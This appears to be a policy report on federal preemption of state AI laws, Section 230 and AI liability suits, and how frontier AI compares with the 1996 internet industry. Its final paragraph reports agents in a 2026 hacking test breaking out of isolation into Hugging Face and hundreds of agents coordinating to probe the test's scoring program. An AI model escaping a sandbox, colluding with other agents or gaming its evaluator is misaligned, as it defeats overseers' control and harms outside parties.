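### Why Congress kept renewing the ban

The moratorium's benefit was easy to see, because a new tax could appear on the bill of every household with an internet connection. The states bore the cost, mostly in taxes they had never collected. Members of Congress could therefore promise voters a saving without giving up federal money. The grandfather clause probably also reduced opposition from the states with the most to lose.

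The end dates helped the ban's supporters too, because anyone who opposed a renewal seemed to be voting for a new tax. In 2014 Pete Sepp of the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, wrote that state and local taxes would rise by $7 billion if the ban expired. The person who made that estimate objected in The Washington Times (2014) that it measured only potential revenue. He wrote that states would first have to decide to tax internet access, and that few officials wanted to.

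An AI pause would be harder to defend at renewal than the internet tax moratorium was. Its savings would go first to developers, and no household would see them on a monthly bill. When it expired, people would regain state protections, some of them popular, such as rules on AI-made sexual images. But companies would by then have built products and businesses that depended on the pause, and they would lobby hard to keep it.

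### Lost revenue and internet adoption

Nobody knows how much the ban cost the states, because it is unclear how many would have taxed internet access. In 2014, *Mazerov on the Risks of Permanently Banning Sales Taxes on Internet Access* put the potential revenue at roughly $7 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service estimates up to $6.5 billion, assuming that every state and locality would apply its sales tax. That is unlikely, since several states had dropped their taxes and California had passed its own ban. The seven states that still taxed access collected about $563 million a year.

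The ban probably had little effect on how many people went online. In a 2013 survey, only about 6 percent of adults who did not use the internet gave the cost of access as the reason. Most of the benefit therefore went to people who would have bought access anyway.

*Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), published by CCIA, the technology trade group that Schruers heads, claims a much larger benefit. It starts from another group's estimate that taxes raising prices by 2.5 percent would have eliminated about 5 million broadband connections in 2014. It then uses studies of connectivity and economic growth to put the lost output at $48 billion.

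In the first step, CCIA calculates that the tax would have reduced fixed connections by 1.2 percent and mobile ones by 1.7 percent. An effect that small can hardly explain how broadband grew from almost nothing in 1998 to more than 90 percent of households, although CCIA presents that growth as a result of the ban. The second step is hard to believe because it implies that each lost connection, fixed or mobile, would have cost the economy an average of about $9,600 a year.

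### Thierer's "learning period"

In May 2024, Thierer proposed using the internet tax ban as a model for AI, and he submitted the proposal to Congress the following month. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer 2024) describes a "learning period" that would block new AI licensing systems, new general-purpose AI regulators and open-ended liability for algorithms. It would cover both federal and state rules, though states would keep some authority over education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer did not say how long the period should last.

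His other model was a 2004 law that limited federal safety rules for commercial human spaceflight. Congress has since extended those limits to 2028, so both of his precedents have lasted far longer than the name "learning period" suggests.

In April 2025, Thierer recommended a temporary pause on state AI laws to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Thierer (2025) acknowledged in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Congress might not agree on a national AI framework, and offered a pause as a way around that problem. In May, the committee included a pause in its part of a large budget bill. Thierer told a reporter that he had not written the text but considered it "an ambitious approach", according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

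### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The House text restricted the states much more broadly than Thierer's proposal, but it did not restrict federal rules. It barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any computer process that produced a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, suggested that this category could include a city's method of deciding which buildings to inspect first.

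The text made exceptions for laws that helped companies deploy AI, and for general laws that treated AI like any comparable system. The House version also exempted criminal laws. But it had no grandfather clause, so it would have suspended AI laws that states had already passed. The tax ban had let existing taxes on internet access continue for more than twenty years.

The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025. The Senate can pass budget bills with a simple majority, but each provision must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore tied the pause to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that his wording put all $42.5 billion of the broadband programme at risk, not just the $500 million the bill added. His version also dropped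 the exemption for criminal laws.

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version, but Blackburn then turned against it, saying Congress should first pass laws on children's safety and privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

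Opposition to preemption is weaker than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the budget procedure and says many senators would still support some ban on state AI laws. But an ordinary bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties.

### Executive action without Congress

House leaders considered attaching preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill in November 2025. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money not meant for building networks. An executive order cannot cancel state laws, but lawsuits and lost grants can lead states to reconsider them.

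Colorado may be an example. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so federal pressure may not have been decisive. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that spring although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

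On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. On 1 July, the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC, the privacy group Butler heads, replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

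### From a three-year pause to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. For three years, it would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

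According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Carson objected that the bill would turn the minimum requirements now set by state law into a federal maximum. His organisation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

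Seven weeks later the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses and people that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

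Trahan's outline of 19 November would change Section 9(b) to floor preemption. If the federal law required developers to report a serious incident within three days, a state could still require a report within one day but could not allow a week. The two laws would be harder to compare if the state set a shorter deadline but required reports of fewer incidents.

She published the outline 16 days after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won the House. Their victory probably strengthened her position. She has not released the full text, and the bill will die if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January. Keith reports that Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year, and that Schruers expected some progress but was unsure how comprehensive it would be.

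| Measure | Activity covered | Length | State laws displaced | Federal rule in their place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | Internet access and online sales | Three years, later permanent | New taxes on access; multiple and discriminatory taxes | None |
| House moratorium (May 2025) | AI models, AI systems and automated decisions | Ten years | Most AI-specific laws, including existing ones | None |
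| Executive order (December 2025) | AI in general | Until a president revokes it | None directly | None |
| Draft bill (June 2026) | Development of AI models | Three years | Laws aimed specifically at development | Safety duties for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Three years, by Fiefia's account | New state duties in those areas | Duties for developers above 10^26 operations |
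| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | As in the FRONTIER Act | Full text unpublished | Rules weaker than the federal ones | The same duties, as a minimum |

### How well the tax precedent fits

Critics of the House moratorium complained that it removed state protections without replacing them. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, answer that when Congress banned state taxes on internet access, it did not create a federal replacement either. They are right, but a state that cannot tax internet access can raise the same money from another tax. If a state cannot require AI developers to test for a particular danger, it may have no other way to get the tests done.

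Frazier and Thierer suggest that states use general laws instead, for example by strengthening discrimination law for all automated lending decisions, not just those that use AI. The House text, which covered automated decision systems as well as AI, might have blocked such a change. General laws also work badly for risks that few other products create, such as the risk that a model helps someone design a biological weapon.

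Goodman also argues that three years, the length of the tax moratorium, is a plausible time for legislators to learn about a technology, while the ten years proposed for AI is "virtually forever in AI time". In Goodman's view, Congress also had a stronger claim to regulate internet transactions, which usually cross state lines, than it has to tell Tennessee how to regulate an AI product that a Tennessee company sells to Tennessee schools.

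Either ban could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass. Some scholars think the Internet Tax Freedom Act is vulnerable to the same reasoning. The Congressional Research Service notes that others think Congress can still give private companies a federal right to be free of certain state rules. The FRONTIER Act should be easier to defend than the House moratorium because it regulates developers directly.

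### The patchwork argument and its price

The main argument for preemption is that complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive even if each is reasonable. Frazier and Thierer cite bills then pending in New York and Illinois that would each have required separate reports and outside audits. Schruers adds that states may define AI products differently, and that small companies may withdraw from states where compliance costs too much.

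The number of state AI bills introduced overstates the problem. CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, or about one in nine.

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends mainly on how much state laws would slow adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA used its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Five months earlier, CCIA had put the federal government's gain from generative AI, given consistent rules, at no more than $269 billion over a decade. The two estimates may cover different kinds of AI, but it is odd that the estimated gain from preemption alone is more than twice as large.

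The Center for American Progress accepts that small companies have some reason to worry about compliance costs, but says large companies would gain at least as much from preemption. It adds that the industry helped create the patchwork by opposing federal privacy bills that would have set common rules. That is a fair criticism of the industry, but it doesn't reduce the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. Carson argues more convincingly that the frontier developers can afford to comply.

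Floor preemption would reduce the patchwork only if the federal rules were strict enough that few states wanted to exceed them. Butler recommends this, asking Congress to match the strongest state protections. The Clean Air Act instead limits variation by letting California get federal permission to set stricter standards for new cars. Other states can adopt California's standards but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. Congress could do the same for AI, but it would have to choose which state could set stricter rules.

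## Does Section 230 protect AI developers, and should they have a shield of their own?

Section 230 probably does not protect an AI developer from lawsuits over what its model writes. Few courts have ruled on the question, and the Supreme Court has not. Developers have mostly relied on other defences. Their case for protection is strongest for products that quote or summarise other people's words.

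### From a search snippet to an agent

Because Section 230 covers only information "provided by another information content provider", many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The example of the dentist falsely accused of reusing needles can show how this test applies to AI.

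A search engine that displays a line from the false post is probably protected by Section 230. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because an excerpt in its search results wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. A federal appeals court ruled for Google, which had made only small automatic changes to other people's text, such as removing spaces.

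Section 230 is harder to apply to summaries, such as when an AI feature reads the dentist's reviews and writes, "Patients report that she reuses needles." The statute lists software that can "digest" content among the tools of a protected service. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed to this language during the *Gonzalez* argument and suggested that the statute protects digesting, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

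Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the federal government, answered that the definition only determines which companies qualify for protection. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, he said YouTube would be liable if it added a blurb saying that a video "shows that John Smith is a murderer". On his view, the developer could be liable even if the AI feature accurately summarised a false review. That would be odd, because the same company could safely display the review itself.

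The developer is in a weaker position if the summary adds an accusation. In 2026 a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating AI-written search summaries that tied two publishers to scams. The AI had confused them with other companies, and none of the linked sources made the connection. The court applied German law, but the law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that American law would also treat Google's AI less favourably than its search engine.

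A chatbot might also invent an accusation, such as that the state suspended the dentist's licence. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both said in 2023 that it does not cover what a chatbot generates, and their reading fits the law's text. If ChatGPT creates illegal content, Cox said, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026)).

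Gorsuch made a similar remark in *Gonzalez*. He said that AI "generates poetry" and that the statute does not protect such content because it goes beyond picking or digesting what others wrote. He offered this as an assumption in a question to a lawyer, so it is only a hint of how he might rule.

Volokh adds a practical reason: no other person wrote a chatbot's inventions, so if Section 230 covered them, the victim could sue nobody.

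Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology group Chamber of Progress, took the other side in 2023, including in a debate on Lawfare's podcast. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that it draws on text other people wrote. Two federal trial courts had also protected search engines' automatic suggestions, reasoning that these only showed which words other people had connected with the plaintiff's name. But a false report of a suspended licence does not reflect anything other people wrote. By January 2026 Miers had changed her mind, and she told Reason that developers are at least partial creators of what their chatbots write.

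The clearest test so far is a suit against Meta by investors who lost money on Chinese penny stocks, alleging that its AI tool had written parts of scammers' advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. The scammers had supplied the idea, but he considered the language the tool added "the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed a related suit that accused Meta only of promoting scammers' advertisements.

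The investors still lost in June. They had argued that Meta's own false statements led them to buy shares, and federal law bars such suits under state law, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Plaintiffs who defeat a Section 230 defence must still prove the rest of their case.

An AI agent, which takes actions on other computer systems, can also fall outside Section 230 when a lawsuit is over what the agent did rather than what the developer published. If a user asked an agent to get a refund from a dentist, and it broke into the dentist's booking system and canceled her appointments, a lawsuit over the break-in would not treat the developer as a publisher. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit said that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, but Techdirt's *Negligence stories* points out that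 it can be hard to tell which person. If the agent posted false reviews instead, the review site could still use Section 230, because the reviews came from someone else.

### Libel suits

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. It held that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the statement as fact, and that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

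If other courts agree about the warnings, developers will have broad protection against libel suits, because warnings are easy to add. The Munich court rejected Google's similar argument that users knew not to trust AI blindly and could check the linked sources.

In July 2026, Google also failed to get an American suit dismissed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's AI made false statements about him and that Google deliberately biased it against him. He bases the second claim on the chatbot's own output. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge thought it too early to rule out deliberate bias.

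### Wrongful-death suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the companies argued that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protects its messages. Character.AI did not invoke Section 230, and an expert quoted by Fortune (2025) saw this as a sign that companies doubt the defense would work. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

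OpenAI has been less consistent about Section 230. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Dick Durbin reminded Sam Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that the law does not apply to generative AI. Altman did not dispute this and said the technology needed "a new framework". Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all* reproduces the exchange. In November 2025, however, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences in a lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself. Defendants often list every defence they might need, so this doesn't show that OpenAI expects to win on it.

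More families have sued since then. The estate of Suzanne Adams blames ChatGPT for feeding the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and himself. That suit is now one of more than a dozen grouped together in California's state courts. In April 2026 a federal judge let Soelberg's estate pursue a separate suit, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In May a Texas couple sued over the death of their 19-year-old son, who they say took a combination of substances that ChatGPT had called safe. OpenAI told CBS News that it had since withdrawn that version of ChatGPT. A Lebanese family sued in October over their 15-year-old son's suicide, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

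OpenAI also faces several suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The suspect in the shooting allegedly used ChatGPT beforehand. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that developers are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended complaints too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

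Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI separately in June. In September he asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

One victim's widow has told the federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). This dispute may matter more in the long run than the one over Section 230, because if judges decide that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output, Congress cannot remove that protection by passing a law.

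### Bills that would deny protection

In 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. It would have removed Section 230's protection against claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. That December, Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, and the bill died with that Congress.

If Cox and Wyden are right, the bill would have changed little for libels that a chatbot invents. It would have mattered more for summaries. The word "use" also created a risk for ordinary platforms, which might have lost protection for posts they moderated with a language model. Reason objects that courts should settle such questions case by case, and that a blanket ban might lead smaller companies to withdraw useful tools.

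Durbin and Hawley took a different approach in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a right for individuals and attorneys general to sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. The classification would settle the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 contains similar product-liability rules and would also repeal Section 230, so it would affect every website that hosts users' posts.

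### Bills that would grant a safe harbour

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to:

1. publish a description of the model's training, testing and limits, and the instructions that shape its behaviour;
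2. tell professionals about its known failures and appropriate uses;
3. update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure.

The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. Professionals would remain responsible for their own work, so an injured patient could still sue a careless doctor. But a patient might get nothing if the doctor had reasonably trusted a faulty system. The bill would not have applied to the cases of Raine or Garcia's son, because neither was a client of a professional using AI.

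California considered a safe harbour based on audits. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer a defence against suits for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The version of the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped that defence. It creates a system for approving independent auditors but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so a jury can still find against a developer that passed.

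OpenAI has also supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to Marcus, a prominent critic of the company. Liability alone may be too weak a deterrent, because a company might not be able to pay for such a disaster. That is a reason to supplement liability with insurance or safety rules rather than remove it.

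### How each rule would affect precautions

Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $20 million of harm a year. A $5 million precaution would reduce the harm to $8 million. Publishing documents or undergoing an audit costs $1 million, and the auditor insists on the precaution.

| Rule | Developer's cheapest choice | Cost to developer | Harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, if victims always win | Take the precaution and pay for the remaining harm | $13 million | $0 |
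| Unconditional immunity | Do nothing | $0 | $20 million |
| Safe harbour for disclosure | Publish the documents only | $1 million | $20 million |
| Safe harbour for passing an audit | Take the precaution and pass the audit | $6 million | $8 million |

Disclosure is more useful if someone acts on it. The RISE Act relies on professionals, who may catch errors if they know a model's weaknesses, but a teenager talking to a chatbot is unlikely to read its technical documents. An audit works only if the auditor is strict. SB 813 lets developers pay their auditors but forbids payment that depends on the result. An auditor could still be lenient to attract more customers.

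Ordinary liability also works less well in practice than in the table. Families may struggle to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, and some injured people never sue. A strict audit could therefore prevent harm that the threat of lawsuits would not, but the victims of any remaining harm would bear the losses themselves.

The need for a shield is weaker than it was after *Stratton Oakmont*, because OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors helped it win *Walters*. Developers may still fear that plaintiffs will use their internal safety research against them, as plaintiffs have done with Meta's. Congress could address that fear by limiting how courts use such research, without blocking the lawsuits.

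Miers wants a new immunity written for generative AI, partly because users sometimes evade reasonable safeguards. But negligence law already lets a developer argue that it took reasonable care, so this problem alone does not require immunity.

### How each protection could end

A single careless company can lose a safe harbour more easily than it can lose Section 230 protection. Under the RISE Act, a developer that stopped updating its documents could lose its protection without a vote in Congress, but ending the safe harbour for the whole industry would still require a new law.

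An agency could tighten an audit-based safe harbour more easily if the legislature let it change the standards. SB 813 requires a state agency to review its criteria for auditors regularly and to set procedures for suspending bad auditors. The final law gives developers no immunity, so California has less to undo if the audits prove worthless, since juries can give them little weight.

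## How far does frontier AI resemble the internet industry of 1996?

Frontier AI is growing about as fast as the internet industry was in 1996, and its leading companies still overtake one another. But those companies are far larger than America Online or Netscape was then, a newcomer needs far more money to compete, and their worst accidents could be much harder to undo. Small firms that build products on other companies' models most closely resemble the internet companies of 1996.

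### Size, money and politics

| | Internet industry, 1996 | Frontier AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 23% of American adults online | OpenAI: 1.2 billion a week worldwide (September 2026) |
| Leading firms' revenue | America Online: $1.09 billion (year to June); Netscape: $346 million | OpenAI: near $70 billion a year (September 2026); Anthropic: over $65 billion a year (July 2026); both unaudited |
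| Capital | About $166,000 of equipment and software for an average internet provider | About $725 billion of planned 2026 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
| Serious competitors | Four national online services and 2,266 internet providers (June) | About five American developers and several Chinese ones |
| Lobbying | Online services lobbied Congress over the Communications Decency Act | Investors and executives launched a political fund with over $100 million (August 2025) |
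| Government dependence | Agencies bought computing and network services, but few relied on a web company | Defense Department contracts of up to $200 million each with four developers (July 2025) |

Estimates of internet use in 1996 depend on who counts as a user. Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007) puts 23 percent of American adults online in 1996 and 36 percent in 1997. Carson gave a figure of 7 percent without a source. New Networks lists estimates from 1996 ranging from 7 million home users to 50 million adults with access, so Carson's figure may come from a narrow definition.

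Revenue grew at a similar pace in both industries. America Online's annual report, *Form 10-K* (1996), shows revenue almost tripling in a year, from $394 million to $1.09 billion. OpenAI's reported revenue has more than tripled since 2025, when it was over $20 billion a year. Prices have about doubled since 1996, so after adjusting for inflation OpenAI now takes in roughly 30 times what America Online did. Companies that sold only web products were smaller than America Online. Yahoo took in about $1.4 million in 1995, and CNNMoney's *Netscape misses target* (1998) reports Netscape's revenue.

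The AI figures are much less reliable than America Online's accounts. They are full-year estimates based on recent revenue, and they come from Axios and Reuters reports that cite unnamed sources. Axios put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion less than seven weeks after another report had put it at over $40 billion.

The two capital figures measure different things. *Re* (Liberman 1996), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, quotes a magazine's survey in which the average internet provider had 13 employees, about 1,800 dial-up customers and $638,000 in yearly revenue. The $725 billion is Tom's Hardware's total of what four giant companies planned to spend as of their first-quarter results, much of it on data centres for other companies to rent. A new developer does not have to match that spending, but renting enough chips for one training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold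 probably costs tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of times what the average provider had invested.

Someone who builds an app on another company's model more closely resembles the internet provider of 1996, which leased telephone lines it could never have afforded to duplicate.

Political influence is harder to compare, because the federal law requiring lobbyists to disclose their spending took effect only in 1996. AI companies can afford a political fight, but they disagree about regulation. The $100 million fund whose backers include OpenAI's president opposes strict state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

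### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Under the American merger guidelines of both 1992 and 2023, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Web browsers are the best-documented market of 1996, because the judge in the Microsoft case made detailed findings about them, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2006) has published. In January 1996 Netscape's Navigator had a little over 80 percent of browser use and Microsoft's Internet Explorer about 5 percent:

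80² + 5² = 6,400 + 25 = 6,425

For AI, The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* gives estimates by the data company Similarweb of visits to seven chatbot websites in March 2026. In order, they are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and Perplexity:

56.72² + 25.46² + 6.02² + 3.74² + 3.44² + 1.99² + 1.64² ≈ 3,934

The chatbot market is highly concentrated, but less than the browser market was in 1996. ChatGPT had 77 percent of visits a year earlier, when the index was over 6,000. Concentration has since stopped falling. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives October shares of 56.6 percent for ChatGPT, 24.7 for Gemini and 11.7 for Claude, which put the index just under 4,000. Claude nearly doubled its share in the seven months to October, mostly by taking share from smaller services. The top three now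 have 93 percent of visits, up from 88.

A different definition of either market changes the answer completely:

| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| Browsers, all use, January 1996 | About 6,400 |
| Browsers, corporate users, December 1996 | About 5,700 |
| Internet access, including online services, June 1996 | About 2,900 |
| Internet access, without online services, June 1996 | About 130 |
| Chatbots, website visits, March 2026 | About 3,900 |
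| Chatbots, visits they send to other sites, April 2026 | About 6,000 |

The corporate figure uses a survey that Microsoft (1997) publicised, with 70 percent for Navigator and 28 percent for Explorer. The two access figures are rough calculations from The Christian Science Monitor's *The Internet Remains In Many Hands, So Far*. It reported that America Online and CompuServe had 11 million subscribers between them, that the largest pure internet provider had 410,000 and that small providers averaged 1,450. With the two big online services in the calculation, the market looks highly concentrated. Without them, it is one of the most fragmented markets imaginable. (Adding Prodigy and the Microsoft Network, whose subscriber numbers the article does not give, would lower the higher figure somewhat.)

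The last row uses Statcounter figures reported by TechRadar, which count the visitors that chatbots send to other websites. ChatGPT sent 76.85 percent of those visitors and Gemini sent 9 percent. Shares also differ between phone apps and websites. Grok had 15.2 percent of the app market in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but only 3.4 percent of website visits in January, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*.

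None of these measures counts companies that pay to use a model inside their own software. This omission matters most for Anthropic, whose reported revenue last summer was higher than OpenAI's, although Claude had only about a tenth of chatbot visits. An antitrust lawyer might care about any of these markets, but for someone worried about dangerous models, the number of companies able to train one matters more than chatbot traffic, and that number is small by every account.

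### Changes of leader and open-weight models

A high concentration index can mislead if the market leader keeps changing. Netscape lost its lead very quickly. The U.S. Department of Justice's trial exhibit *Netscape Client Revenue, Browser + Subscription, 95Q1 To 98Q1* shows the company's browser revenue falling from $58 million in the last quarter of 1996 to nothing at the start of 1998, when it gave the browser away.

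Large companies also failed at getting people online. AT&T offered its telephone customers a year of limited free internet access and received 600,000 requests for the software, but by June 1996 it had filled just over a quarter of them. CompuServe closed a service for families after signing up 102,000 customers in eight months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Ups and Downs*.

Netscape lost to Microsoft, an established company, rather than to a start-up with a better browser. By August 1998 Navigator had 48 percent of the market and Explorer had 49 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, had dropped to about 4,700, so the market looked more competitive just as Microsoft was taking it over. The judge in the Microsoft antitrust case found that Explorer would have gained far less if Microsoft had not used its Windows monopoly to promote it.

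Google's Gemini may owe some of its growth to a similar advantage. Its share of visits rose from 6 to 25 percent in a year, and the likely reason, according to The Decoder, is Google's promotion of it on Android phones. No court has found that promotion unlawful. Still, a falling index is weak evidence of open competition when the challenger already controls the device.

Model quality changes faster than market share. On 7 September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 points on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model led with 58. But the lead has mostly moved among the same few developers, so a newcomer can infer little about its own chances from these changes.

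Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are stronger evidence against lasting dominance. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed its open model scored 46 points on the same index, well behind Anthropic's 58 but good enough for many uses. Brookings says such models are already reducing developers' profit margins.

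Brookings also expects developers to respond by moving into applications, where customers find it harder to switch. It bases this on what happened after the Telecommunications Act, which was meant to encourage competition. Telephone companies bundled services to keep customers, and "scale won." A less concentrated industry is not necessarily safer, because nobody can recall the copies of an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

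### Users' posts and developers' products

Most of the harm in the Section 230 cases began with someone other than the platform, such as whoever wrote the fake advertisement about Kenneth Zeran. When a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, there is no such third party to blame.

The difference is smaller for platforms' own features, such as endless feeds, because these are also company products. The older dispute over hosts' liability for users' posts also remains, because people can post a chatbot's libels on Facebook.

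### Gradual and sudden harm

The mental-health effects of Facebook built up over years and in many people. A government can measure a harm like that and change its policy. AI developers also worry about harms that could happen once, quickly and on a large scale, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

An example shows why waiting works worse for the second kind. Suppose a product does $1 billion of damage every year. A government that waits five years loses $5 billion, but it ends up with good evidence of the harm. Now suppose experts disagree about whether AI has a 1 percent or a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster:

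- If the true figure is 1 percent, the chance of five quiet years is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent.
- If it is 0.1 percent, the chance is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5 percent.

Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 49 percent chance after five uneventful years, so they would have learned almost nothing about the danger by waiting.

There is more to learn from near misses, and several happened in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed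 the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it.

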